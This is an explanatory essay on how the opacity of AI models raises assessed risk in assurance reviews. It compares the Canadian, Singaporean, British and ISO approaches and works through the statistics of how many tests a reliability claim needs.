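# How the opacity of AI models raises assessed risk in the assurance of AI-enabled systems

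## What assurance assessments do and what opacity means

An assurance assessment is a review to decide whether a system is safe and reliable enough to use. Engineers have long carried out such reviews on machinery, aircraft and medical devices. Systems that contain an AI model are harder to assess because often nobody, including the developer, can tell how the model turns an input into an output. This is called opacity. Assessors tend to rate an opaque system as riskier than one whose workings they can follow, and for this reason they usually rate large models as riskier than small ones.

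A public benefits office might want software to sort incoming claims into those to pay, refuse or pass to a caseworker. One candidate is a decision tree, a small machine-learning model that works as a chart of yes-or-no questions (is the income below the limit? does the claimant have a second job?) that a clerk could follow by hand. The other is a large language model, a general-purpose text model with billions of numerical weights, which can read the whole file, including handwritten letters. Even if the language model does a little better on untidy files, the office has reason to hesitate. In *AI Assurance*, Robbins, Eris and colleagues (2024) cite a poll by Harris and their employer, MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Most Americans polled had reservations about AI for access to government benefits, and only 48 percent believed that AI is safe and secure.

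### Who assesses, and what they decide

People in several professions do this work. Robbins and colleagues name system vendors, government programme owners, independent assurance laboratories and regulators as the likely users of an assurance plan. The plan sets out what a team will check, who will check it and how the checking will continue once the system is running. At the benefits office, the vendor would probably supply most of the test results, an outside laboratory might repeat some of them, and a senior official would sign.

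A fuller account of the process comes from the US Defense Department, where Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose a procedure for military programmes. It is a proposal by staff and contractors, and the department has not made it policy, but little in it applies only to soldiers. They define assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will do what its owners intend, within a stated scope and over its whole life, without bringing unacceptable risks. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about the system is true. One such claim might be that the sorting software never refuses an eligible claimant before a caseworker has seen the file. (Robbins and colleagues use "assurance" for the process of finding and managing risks, where the Defense Department paper means the result.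 Ariel Kapusta co-wrote both.)

The assurance process starts with a need, a system or system design, and the records of its development. The team uses these to write its claims, and decides in advance what evidence would support each claim and who has the authority to accept it. Then it gathers the evidence. Kapusta and colleagues count tests, audits, inspections, simulations and surveys as assessment. The team fixes the problems it finds, checks the fixes and repeats the process until the responsible people accept the case for the system as a whole.

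An assurance assessment produces a decision and an argument for it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the decision as a determination of whether the system achieves its purpose and whether deployment should proceed. It gives the choice between performance and transparency as an example of a trade-off that may need regular review, and the benefits office faces roughly this choice. Kapusta and colleagues leave each programme to set its own level of acceptable risk. Acceptance holds only while the system stays within its scope and its risks stay tolerable, so a retrained model or a change in the benefit rules can reopen the question. *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, a position paper from the Norwegian certification company DNV, goes further and treats assurance of AI as a continuous process that one-time assessments cannot replace.

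### Risk, and the understanding of risk

Kapusta and colleagues take their definition of risk from MIL-STD-882E, the Defense Department's standard for system safety. Risk is a combination of the severity of a mishap and the probability that it will occur. A mishap is an event or series of events that results in harm. Kapusta and colleagues replace the standard's list of harms with a broader notion that includes damage to individuals, society and the mission. For the benefits office, the obvious mishap is a wrongful refusal. Its severity might be a month without rent money, and its probability is the share of eligible claimants whom the software turns away.

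Controls can reduce either the likelihood or the severity of harm. A caseworker who reads every refusal before it goes out makes a wrongful refusal less likely, and an emergency payment during an appeal makes the harm from one less severe. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, defines the risk that remains after such treatment as residual risk. Some risk always remains, so the decision depends on whether that risk is acceptable.

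Kapusta and colleagues add that assessors should judge both the known residual risks and "the risks related to the understanding of risks". They use the phrase once and do not define it. The natural reading is that an estimate of risk can itself be wrong, and that the decision should take that chance into account. Suppose the office estimates that its software wrongly refuses one eligible claim in 200. That is a known residual risk. The risk in the understanding is that the true figure could be one in 30, because the software mishandles some kind of claim that nobody thought to look for.

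In the Defense Department paper, Kapusta and colleagues observe that deep neural networks often behave as "black boxes" whose behaviour is hard to predict across all scenarios, that small changes to an input can produce chaotic changes in the output, and that a lack of explainability makes failures harder to diagnose. The paper does not explicitly connect these problems to assurance assessments, but an assessor who can neither predict nor diagnose a model's failures has a poor understanding of its risks, whatever those risks turn out to be.

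Somebody has to have this understanding. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out that a good safety case (an assurance case about safety) used to be sufficient evidence that its writers understood the system. They think that inference is failing, partly because of pressure to move fast and partly because AI tools can now generate coherent documents without anyone understanding them. They propose that the decision-maker state in writing what they understand, what they do not understand and whether those gaps matter. They have devised tests for such statements but have not yet tried them on anyone, so it is unknown how useful the method is in practice. Under this method, an official who approved the language model would have to write that nobody can explain how it arrives at a refusal.

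### Three sources of opacity

In a 2016 article on how machine-learning algorithms "think", Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, and later writers still start from her list. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) gives them as deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in many dimensions and human-scale reasoning. The distinction matters to an assessor because disclosure, the first remedy people turn to, works very differently on each.

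Disclosure can remove opacity that comes from secrecy. The standard example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that COMPAS is a statistical model that any reviewer with the right training could assess if trade-secret protection didn't prevent it. According to Rost, forced disclosure would restore oversight. When the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the tool in *State v. Loomis*, it could not verify the method. It allowed courts to keep using COMPAS, but required written warnings about its limits and barred judges from treating its score as decisive. A benefits office that uses a small decision tree could face the same problem if the vendor sold the tree as a sealed product, because even a small model is easy to read only for people who have access to it.

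Disclosure can also be partial. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) lists what the operator of an algorithm might release: the model, its objective, its code, the training data or just their sources, the validation protocol and the validation results. An operator worried about trade secrets can offer a high-level description instead, which may be enough to assess some claims but not others. From such a description, the office could learn that the tree uses income and residence but not where the income threshold is set, and a misplaced threshold is the sort of error that would turn eligible people away.

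When opacity comes from a lack of expertise, disclosure helps only if the material reaches someone who can understand it. The same decision tree may be opaque to the head of an office and clear to an analyst who works there. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, draw on Burrell to conclude that opacity depends on the user as well as on the system. This kind of opacity is the cheapest for an organisation with a budget to fix, because it can hire an analyst.

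Scale and complexity can also make a model opaque. The office could download a language model whose developer has published every weight, employ excellent engineers, and still be unable to explain how the model sorts a claim. In *From Apophatic Interpretability to Accountable Explainability*, Herrera, Gama and colleagues (2026) call this opacity a structural feature of complex models that can persist even when the system is deterministic and fully specified. Wood and Rebera distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A model may be opaque in practice because it has too many connections for anyone to examine, or because its developer retrains it every few weeks and each review is out of date before it ends. A model is opaque in principle if no person is in a position to understand it at all. Some of their grounds for opacity in principle seem too weak for that label. One is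 that people may not yet know the relevant mathematics, which could change, though that possibility is little help to an assessor who has to decide this year.

Rost holds that disclosure partly deals with complexity, but his discussion could mislead here because his example is about the number of systems to review. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,250 AI-enabled medical devices. Reviewers can assess each device, and the difficulty is how many there are. More staff would help with that, but would help much less with a single model that no reviewer can understand.

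Opacity can be called withheld information when it exists because a supplier keeps something back, and inherent opacity when it remains despite full access. A commercial language model that customers can reach only over the internet has both. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) sorts opacity by whether it stems from power structures, the method of processing or the informational content of the data. That scheme grew out of data protection and automated decisions. Burrell's scheme fits an assessor's question more closely because it indicates what a demand for documents can achieve.

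### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

People use these words loosely, and official documents are not much stricter. *The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) reviewed about 50 assurance documents for MITRE and found many conflicting definitions and some terms with no definition. Its own map of the field lists "transparent" as a specific need under several headings.

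NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) distinguishes transparency, explainability and interpretability. Transparency concerns what information about a system is available to the people who deal with it, and covers what happened. Explainability concerns the mechanism, or how the system reached a decision. Interpretability concerns the meaning of the output, or why the system reached that decision. At the benefits office, a log showing that version 3 of the software refused a claim on Tuesday provides transparency, but it doesn't show how the software reached that decision.

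Machine-learning researchers more often use interpretability to mean the degree to which people can understand a model's internal computation, which is closer to what NIST calls explainability. This usage is more helpful for assurance because it separates interpretability from explanation. An explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output, and it may not match the computation that produced that output. For the decision tree, the two match because the path through the chart is the computation. If asked why it refused a claim, the language model will produce a fluent paragraph, but fluency doesn't guarantee that the paragraph describes what happened inside the model. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* expressed hope that equipping systems with explanations could address both technical illiteracy and the mismatch of scale, but that depends on the explanations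 matching the computation.

### How opacity raises a rating

NIST writes in *Framing Risk* that "inscrutable AI systems can complicate risk measurement", and attributes inscrutability to limited explainability or interpretability, missing transparency or documentation, and uncertainties inherent in AI systems. NIST is revising the framework that contains this chapter, so the wording may change. Complicating the measurement of risk is different from increasing it, and the chapter warns that being unable to measure a system's risks does not imply that they are either high or low. This leaves open why an opaque system should get a worse rating.

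One route is direct scoring, in which the assessor treats opacity as a fault in its own right and raises the rating by the amount the scheme assigns to it. Robbins and colleagues, for example, list interpretability with safety and security among the characteristics from which assurance risks may arise. There is a decent argument for this approach. Kapusta and colleagues regard explainability as a way of controlling some risks, because it can help users avoid certain mishaps, and a system without it has one control fewer. NIST adds that people often need transparency to obtain redress for incorrect outputs. Even a claimant who was correctly refused loses something if she cannot learn why.

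Opacity also raises assessed risk by limiting the evidence available to the analyst. It is difficult to determine whether an opaque system is accurate, secure or fair, although NIST acknowledges that a transparent system is not necessarily any of these. Suppose the benefits office will tolerate wrongly refusing one eligible claim in 100, and that in trials both models wrongly refuse about one in 200. An analyst reads the decision tree, finds that all the errors pass through a badly worded question about second jobs, and is satisfied that the other branches follow the benefit rules. She is willing to say that the tree's true error rate is below one in 150. For the language model, she has the same trial result but cannot inspect the rest of the system. Because testing alone supports only limited claims, she is unwilling to set an upper bound below one in 50. The tree therefore passes and the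 language model fails, although their true error rates may be identical.

In this invented case, the language model gets the worse rating only because the analyst used the ceiling. The two models would have tied on the best single estimate. But assurance, as Kapusta and colleagues define it, requires grounds for confidence, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to deploy the system. The worse rating is therefore compatible with NIST's warning, because the language model may well be safe even though the office lacks the grounds to say so.

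What can lower a risk rating depends on how opacity raised it. Sound evidence from any source can lower a cautious estimate of the error rate, even if the model stays as opaque as before. A penalty for opacity itself should shrink only when people understand the model better. An assessor who applies the penalty and also assumes a pessimistic error rate because nobody could inspect the model may be counting the same fact against the office twice, unless the penalty represents a separate harm, such as the claimant's lost chance to contest the reasons for her refusal.

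## How opacity enters a risk rating

The analyst at the benefits office could judge for herself how much opacity should count against the language model. Most assessors use a form or rulebook that sets this in advance, and these vary considerably. Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire that adds points for opacity. Financial supervisors in Singapore and Britain have treated opacity as one part of a model's complexity, which helps determine how closely a bank must monitor the model. For safety equipment, an international technical report classifies AI technology by whether engineers have any accepted way to show that it is safe.

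### Points in the Canadian questionnaire

A Canadian federal department that wants to automate an administrative decision, such as whether to pay a benefit, must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The department completes the assessment at the start of design and again before the system goes live, then publishes the final result.

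Answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score with a maximum of 169. Data can contribute up to 55 of those points, the effects of the decision 52, the project 22, the system 17, the algorithm 15 and the type of decision 8. The score as a percentage of the maximum determines the impact level. Level I (little to no impact) runs from 0 to 25 percent, Level II (moderate) from 26 to 50, Level III (high) from 51 to 75, and Level IV (very high) from 76 to 100.

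Two of the questions about the algorithm concern opacity, and both take a yes or no answer. According to the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), one is whether the algorithm "will be a (trade) secret" and the other is whether the algorithmic process "will be difficult to interpret or to explain". These correspond fairly well to withheld information and inherent opacity, so a department can in principle record one without the other.

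Neither can change the result much. The 15 points for the algorithm are 8.9 percent of the total, and each level is about 25 percentage points wide. If a department gave the worst answer to every question in that part, including whether the algorithm keeps learning in use and whether it takes account of protected characteristics, its score would rise by about a third of a level. A system that nobody understands can stay at Level I if little depends on its decisions and its data are innocuous. This is defensible in a tool for measuring impact, but it means that opacity mostly affects the rating of systems that already score close to the next level.

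Published results show the points only for the answer that the department chose. In the two assessments discussed below, both departments answered "no" to both opacity questions and received no points, so neither document shows how many points a "yes" adds. Suppose it adds three. A Canadian benefits office with 41 points from its other answers would score 24.3 percent, which is Level I. If it also answered that its model is difficult to explain, it would have 44 points, or 26.0 percent, which is Level II. Three points can change the level only for a project just below a boundary. Since a level spans about 42 points, that would be roughly one project in 14 if scores were spread evenly, which they probably aren't.

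For a project at the boundary between Levels I and II, though, the difference in requirements is substantial. Under version 0.10.0 of the tool, Level I required no peer review or public notice, but the department had to publish a general explanation of common decision results. At Level II, it had to either consult an outside expert and publish the review or a summary of it, or publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. It also had to post a plain-language notice and give a meaningful explanation to each client it refused a benefit.

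### The mitigation deduction

The 41 mitigation questions carry up to 77 points, 10 for consultations and 67 for "de-risking measures", which cover data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. If the department earns at least 80 percent of these points, the tool takes 15 percent off the raw risk score. Otherwise it takes off nothing. Eighty percent of 77 is 61.6, so a department needs at least 62 points to get the deduction.

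The deduction would lower the benefits office's score from 44 points to 37.4, or 22.1 percent, and return it to Level I. That 6.6-point reduction is more than twice the number of points assumed to be added for admitting that the model is hard to explain. The deduction grows with the raw score, and at 100 points or more it is at least 15 points, as much as the whole algorithm section can add.

An office can qualify for the deduction without anyone understanding the model better. It can miss 15 mitigation points and still qualify. One of the 41 mitigation questions is whether the system can produce reasons for its decisions, and no mitigation answer earned more than two points in the employment-insurance assessment described below. An office could therefore answer "no" to that question, do well on consultation, data quality and privacy, and still receive the deduction.

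In the worked example, the office reached Level II only because it admitted that its model was hard to explain. Version 0.10.0 makes individual explanations compulsory from Level II, but the deduction then removes that duty. It is a little perverse that a claimant would lose her right to an explanation under the scheme partly because the office had consulted widely and handled her data properly. Some other law might still give her that right.

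A department that can tick four-fifths of a long list of good practices is probably better run than one that cannot, and a modest discount for that seems reasonable. To keep departments from claiming credit twice, the tool does not lower a project's level when they carry out the measures that level requires. The level changes only when the department completes a new assessment with updated information. But the designers did not present the deduction as a remedy for opacity, and a fall in a project's score from 44 to 37.4 does not show that anyone has made the model less opaque.

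### Two published assessments

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a real system similar to the imaginary benefits office. When new information arrives about an employment-insurance claim, an officer must decide whether the benefit should change. There are about 300,000 of these recalculations each year, and the number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, to predict whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The programme can then close the cases with no predicted change and send the others to officers, with random manual checks on the closed cases.

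The assessment, made with version 0.10.0, gave the system a score of 30 and put it at Level 1. The department declared that the process would not be difficult to interpret or explain, which added no points to the score. In the mitigation questions, it reported that the system could not produce reasons for its decisions or recommendations when required, and that the audit trail could not help generate a statement of reasons.

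Both answers can be true. An analyst can explain in general terms how a random forest works, and can read any single tree in it, even if the software has no function for writing out reasons. But a person whose file the programme closed would want to know why the model expected no change in her case, and by the department's own account the system couldn't provide that explanation. The form lets the department, which has an interest in the answer, decide what "difficult" means and for whom.

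A "yes" would probably not have changed the impact level. On the current scale, 30 points is 17.8 percent and 33 is 19.5 percent, both well within Level I. These percentages are only a rough guide because the questionnaire has grown since version 0.10.0 of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, which had around 80 questions according to its start page, compared with 106 today.

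The performance figure deserves more attention than the opacity answer. The department wrote that the model "accurately identifies claims with no change in benefits at a rate of 90%". This could mean that nine in ten of the claims it marks as unchanged really are unchanged, or that it finds nine in ten of the unchanged claims. If the first reading is right, up to one in ten closed files has a wrong result. The department says the worst case is that the model marks a claim as unchanged when the person is owed more, but the 90 percent figure was entered in a free-text box and did not affect the score. The one point on that topic came from the department's judgement that the economic impact would be small.

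*Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, from Canada's immigration department (IRCC) and reproduced on an immigration-advice website, exposes a different weakness. It covers two tools that sort work permit applications and confirm eligibility in routine cases. Staff wrote the rules by hand, without machine learning, and lawyers, data scientists and experienced officers review them, so IRCC understands its tools well. The department withholds the rules from the public to protect the integrity of the immigration system, but it answered "no" to the question about a "(trade) secret" and received no points for that answer.

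The brackets around "trade" allow for this. The answer is correct if the question is about commercial secrecy, but hard to defend if it is about secrecy in general. The tools scored 52 and reached Level 2 for reasons unconnected with opacity, including very high stakes (four points), public scrutiny or litigation (three) and the use of judgement or discretion (four). Two assessments are too few to show how departments usually answer, but they show that a random forest without reasons and a secret rulebook can both receive an opacity score of zero on the questionnaire.

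### Unknown answers

Under the Government of Canada's guidance on the tool, a department that does not know an answer must choose the lowest-scoring option. This instruction matters more for opaque systems than either opacity question.

This scoring is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department that doesn't know whether it has a safeguard gets no credit for it. It is not cautious for risk questions, because a department that doesn't know whether a risk is present scores as though the risk were absent or as small as possible. The analyst at the benefits office couldn't inspect the language model, so she instead allowed for a higher error rate than the trials had shown.

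Opacity can lower a score in this way because it leaves other questions unanswered. Suppose the benefits office buys a sealed product whose vendor will not discuss its data sources or connections. In the published assessments, drawing on data from multiple sources added four points to each department's score, and connecting to other IT systems added another four. An office that cannot answer those two questions would avoid eight points by following the instruction. If a "yes" to each opacity question adds three points, admitting full opacity would add only six. The office could then receive a lower impact score with a secretive vendor than with an open one.

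The rule can be defended because departments first complete the assessment when they have hardly begun to design the system, and many answers are then unknown for innocent reasons. The second assessment, before the system goes live, should fill the gaps, and a department may have to produce documentary evidence on request. But the rule also applies after the first assessment, and a vendor can easily leave questions unanswered beyond the design phase.

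The spring 2025 wording is better in places. A department can answer "Unsure" when asked whether the training data represent its clients or contain biases that could lead to discrimination, but it must then explain why. The opacity questions don't offer this option. Giving unknown answers the highest score instead of the lowest would encourage departments to find the answers, but it would also inflate nearly every early assessment, and officials might learn to ignore the first result.

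### Complexity in the Singapore guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (2025), the country's central bank and financial regulator, opened a consultation on draft guidelines for AI in finance. The draft proposed that institutions assess the "risk materiality" of each use of AI along three dimensions: impact, complexity and reliance. Chambers' *Fintech 2026*, a legal guide, explains that impact means the possible consequences if the AI fails or someone misuses it, complexity arises from the technology, its novelty or its data, and reliance depends on how far people remain involved. The draft placed opacity under complexity, where Waystone's *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026), a compliance firm's summary, lists "model opacity" alongside data issues.

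Neither summary includes points or weights. Banks will probably choose their own, since the Authority wants institutions to apply the guidelines in proportion to their own risks. One bank might raise every rating by a step for high complexity, while another might count complexity only where the impact is already serious. The two could rate the same opaque model differently and both follow the guidelines.

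The draft also asked for two ratings. According to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore*, these covered inherent and residual materiality, the risk before and after controls. Canada also reports two figures, a raw and a current score, but the current score is always either the same as the raw score or 15 percent lower. A Singapore bank that wants a lower residual rating has to justify the size of the reduction. This takes more work and is easier to fudge, but it lets a supervisor ask which control reduced which risk.

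The rating then affects how much explainability the bank must provide. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a law firm's note on the draft, an institution should use the assessed materiality of each use to decide how much transparency and explainability it requires. This looks circular, because a model that is hard to explain scores high on complexity, which raises its materiality and therefore the amount of explanation the bank must provide.

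Baker McKenzie's list of considerations for setting the level of explainability includes how far the final decision relies on the AI and how much it affects customers or risk management, but not complexity. That seems right, because how much explanation a loan applicant needs depends on what she stands to lose, and the difficulty of producing it is the bank's problem. A bank that cannot produce the explanation has to find another model or persuade its supervisor that other controls are enough.

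The Authority issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026, but press reports do not make clear whether opacity still raises the rating itself. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) gives two examples of factors in the risk assessment: the potential consequences of poor performance and the autonomy the institution grants the system. These correspond roughly to impact and reliance. The article does not mention complexity, so the Authority may have dropped that dimension or the reporter may have left it out.

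Opacity still matters elsewhere in the final text. The Straits Times reports that institutions should assess a model's transparency and explainability before deciding to use an outside supplier's tool. Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* (2026) adds that institutions should obtain adequate assurances from suppliers and put compensating controls in place where these fall short. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that an institution that still cannot bring the risk within its appetite should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. Opacity can therefore affect whether a bank uses a supplier's model, whatever the model's materiality rating.

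Opacity matters much less where little is at stake. Under the final guidelines, basic policies such as a ban on entering confidential information are acceptable where poor performance is unlikely to do material harm. The Straits Times' examples include drafting and proofreading e-mails and summarising internal meeting notes, tasks for which an office would use a large language model. The same model would attract far more scrutiny in a credit decision, although it would be just as opaque. The Canadian questionnaire, by contrast, would add the same points for an unexplainable model however trivial its task.

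The requirement for Singapore's banks to rate their models takes effect a year before the explainability expectations that follow from the rating. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, lists 7 October 2027 as the date for the requirements on oversight and risk management systems, which include the materiality assessment, and 7 October 2028 for those on life cycle controls, which include transparency and explainability.

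### Tiers in British banking

The Bank of England's Supervisory Statement SS1/23, issued in 2023, covers every kind of model a bank uses, from a spreadsheet formula for loan losses to a neural network. It applies to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements from their own models. These banks sort their models into tiers by materiality and complexity, and models in higher tiers get more intensive validation, meaning review by people who did not build them. When judging complexity, a bank may consider measures of the model's interpretability, explainability and transparency.

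There is no points score, and the word "may" leaves a bank some freedom. Opacity is also only one factor in the complexity judgement, alongside others such as the quality of the input data and the choice of method. A bank could move a model up a tier solely because it is opaque, or leave it where it is if it judges the model simple enough in other respects.

A higher risk tier mainly brings more scrutiny. Suppose a bank sets credit limits with two models, a formula with eight inputs and a neural network, and the same amount of lending depends on each. The bank might have its validators review the formula every three years and the network every year, because they are more likely to find something in the network that the developers missed. This schedule does not imply that the network will lose more money.

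This is a sensible use of a rating, but it depends on more review making up for less understanding. That often works for a moderately complicated model, but if no reviewer can follow the model, a second annual review may mostly repeat the first.

### Classes in ISO/IEC TR 5469

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly when someone needs it, for example a sensor that stops a factory press when a hand comes too close. Established standards prescribe how to specify, build and check such equipment, on the assumption that engineers can trace a requirement through the design to a test. But a trained model may have no identifiable part that implements a given requirement.

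ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, sorts AI technology into three classes according to how well existing functional safety standards apply to it. For Class I, engineers can apply those standards. For Class II, the standards are not enough by themselves, but engineers can identify the properties the technology needs and find methods to achieve and check them. For Class III, no known set of properties and methods is sufficient.

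The report discusses transparency and explainability as one group of risk factors among several, so opacity alone does not determine the class. A fairly opaque component might still reach Class II if engineers could demonstrate the necessary properties another way. A small decision tree with fixed thresholds would probably fit Class I. A large language model controlling the press would be a strong candidate for Class III, in which case the manufacturer would have no accepted way to justify that use, however well the model performed in trials.

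TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives guidance and cannot forbid anything. ISO and IEC have since worked on a successor, TS 22440, intended to set requirements. TR 5469's approach is still useful because it separates two things that the other schemes tend to merge. The amount of harm the press could do determines how reliable the stopping function has to be. The class indicates whether anyone knows how to show that an AI component is that reliable.

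### What opacity changes

| Scheme | What opacity changes | When it makes a difference | What can offset it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian questionnaire | Points towards an impact level | Near the boundary between two levels | A 15 percent deduction, earned by mitigation of any kind |
| Singapore guidelines | The materiality rating in the draft; controls and the choice of supplier in the final text as reported | Where poor performance could do material harm | Controls whose effect the institution has to justify |
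| SS1/23 | The model's tier, and so the intensity of validation | Where it moves the model up a tier | Simplicity in other respects |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Whether known methods can justify the technology | Before engineers put the component in a safety role | Methods that demonstrate the required properties |

These schemes encourage different responses to an opaque model. Under the Canadian one, the easiest response is to collect the mitigation points that take the least work. A Singapore bank has more reason to press its supplier for information, because the supplier could lose the contract over a bad answer. The bank in London needs a larger validation budget. The press manufacturer may have to keep the model out of the safety function altogether. Only pressing the supplier and limiting the model's role do much about the opacity, the first by reducing it and the second by making less depend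 on the model.

A strict admissibility test can exclude a model that would have been safer than the alternative. If a neural network would detect hands near a press more reliably than a light beam does, excluding it because nobody can explain it could lead to injuries. Ratings based on points or tiers avoid this problem because they nearly always leave a way to approve the system. However, they can lead a department to approve a system it doesn't understand just because its total risk score is low.

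### The double-counting objection

A critic might say that none of these schemes should rate opacity at all. The US Defense Department's standard defines risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and its probability, and opacity is neither. If opacity hides errors, the assessor should allow for that in the probability, and any separate penalty would count the same concern twice.

The benefits office could easily count the language model's opacity twice. The analyst's ceiling on wrongful refusals was one in 50 for the language model, three times her ceiling for the decision tree, although the two did equally well in trials. That gap already accounts for opacity. If the office's procedure then adds a penalty because the model might contain hidden errors, it counts that possibility a second time.

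An assessor can test such a penalty by supposing that a perfect audit has shown that each model wrongly refuses exactly one eligible claim in 200. If she would then drop the penalty, it was standing in for missing evidence about errors and should have shrunk as evidence came in. If she would keep it, she must have some other harm in mind. For example, a person whom the language model refuses still cannot learn why, and if the benefit rules change, nobody can say which part of the model needs to change.

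By this test, the objection has less force against the Canadian tool than one might expect. The tool's impact questions cover how serious an effect is, how long it lasts and whether the department can reverse it. Its scoring includes no estimate, cautious or otherwise, of how often the system will be wrong (the 90 percent in the employment-insurance assessment did not affect the score). Points for opacity therefore act as a crude substitute for a probability estimate rather than duplicating one. The main problem is that these points never shrink, so even after an excellent trial, a department would still receive the same points for a model that it found hard to explain.

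The Canadian score could double-count opacity in another way. A model that cannot give reasons may gain risk points for being difficult to explain and also lose mitigation points for being unable to produce reasons. But the lost mitigation points affect the final score only if they take a department below the 80 percent threshold. The employment-insurance system lost the points for reasons, but its mitigation score was 29, too low to earn any deduction. The department had also declared the system not difficult to explain, so its opacity in effect did not count towards the score.

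The objection also depends on what a rating is for. Counting something twice is a mistake in an estimate, such as a forecast of how many claimants the office will wrongly refuse, but it need not be one in a rule for allocating attention. For example, a British bank might respond to a neural network's opacity by putting the model in a higher tier and also holding extra capital in case its loss estimates are wrong. Validators examine the model more closely because of the higher tier, and the capital covers losses from errors they may miss.

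The bank would be wrong to add the two together and reject the network because the sum looks too large. The same applies to the benefits office when it finally decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the calculation already includes the analyst's ceiling of one in 50, the office should add more for opacity only to cover separate harms that it can name. The loss of reasons harms every refused claimant, including those the office was right to refuse, so the size of that harm depends on how many people the office refuses and how much they need the money. A flat three points, the same for a benefits decision as for a parking permit, is a poor measure of it.

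## Why testing alone supports only limited claims

Engineers rarely rely on tests alone to assess conventional software. They also review the design, read the code and analyse it, for example by tracing how a wrong value in one part could reach another. A test shows what the program did with one input, whereas someone who reads a line of code can often tell what it will do with every input that reaches it. Suppose the decision tree at the benefits office has a branch that wrongly refuses people with a foreign widow's pension, who make up one in 20,000 eligible claimants. A test on a random sample of 3,000 eligible claims would have an 86 percent chance of including none of theirs and so missing the fault, which an analyst could find in an afternoon by reading the tree.

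The language model has no such branch to read. The office can review only the ordinary software around it and any training data the supplier provides. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, list this opacity among the reasons safety cases designed for aircraft and nuclear plants do not carry over to AI systems. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, write that classical assurance requires near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for AI and machine learning. An assessor without that understanding has to base most of the case on tests.

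### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose the software wrongly refuses each eligible claimant with the same probability, p, and the office tests it on a random sample of eligible claims. The chance of a correct result on one test is 1 − p, and the chance of n correct results in a row is (1 − p)^n. The office wants to conclude, with confidence C, that the true failure rate is below p. It therefore needs a run so long that software with a failure rate of p would complete it with a probability of at most 1 − C. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives the number of tests:

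n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Showing that a failure rate is no higher than one in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence requires ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or 2,995 tests after rounding up, all without a failure. For one in 10,000 at 99 percent confidence, the number is 46,050. Most of the increase comes from the lower failure rate, which multiplies the number of tests by about ten. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99 percent adds only about half as many tests again.

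*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that 95 percent confidence typically means that software worse than the target would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing every test. It does not mean that this software has a 95 percent probability of meeting the target, because that probability also depends on what the office had reason to believe before it started testing.

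The tests take little effort to run, but somebody has to decide the right answer for each file. If a caseworker needs 20 minutes per file, 2,995 files take about 1,000 hours. Checking enough files to support the stricter claim takes more than 15,000 hours, roughly nine years of one person's work.

The formula also requires a run without a single failure, which most AI components are unlikely to achieve. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, use a version that allows some errors. In their example, a car's stop-sign recognition component must miss no more than one sign in 500, and testing must show this with 99.99 percent confidence. On 100,000 test images with stop signs, the component may miss at most 148. A component exactly at the target rate would miss 200 on average, but the limit is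 lower because a component that misses more than one sign in 500 could still do well on the test by chance.

The same method can check the analyst's ceiling of one in 50 for the language model, which wrongly refused about one eligible claim in 200 in its trials. If the trial covered 200 eligible claims and produced one wrongful refusal, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is about one in 43, so her caution was justified. If it covered 1,200 claims and produced six, the upper limit is just under the office's limit of one in 100. An analyst who still insists on one in 50 after the larger trial must doubt that the trial is a good guide to the claims the office will receive. She may well be right, but more tests of the same kind would not show whether she is.

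### Very low failure rates

An office can usually correct a wrongful refusal, but where one failure can kill a planeload of people, the permitted failure rate is far lower and the testing needed to confirm it becomes impractical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years, on average before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, a team could still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

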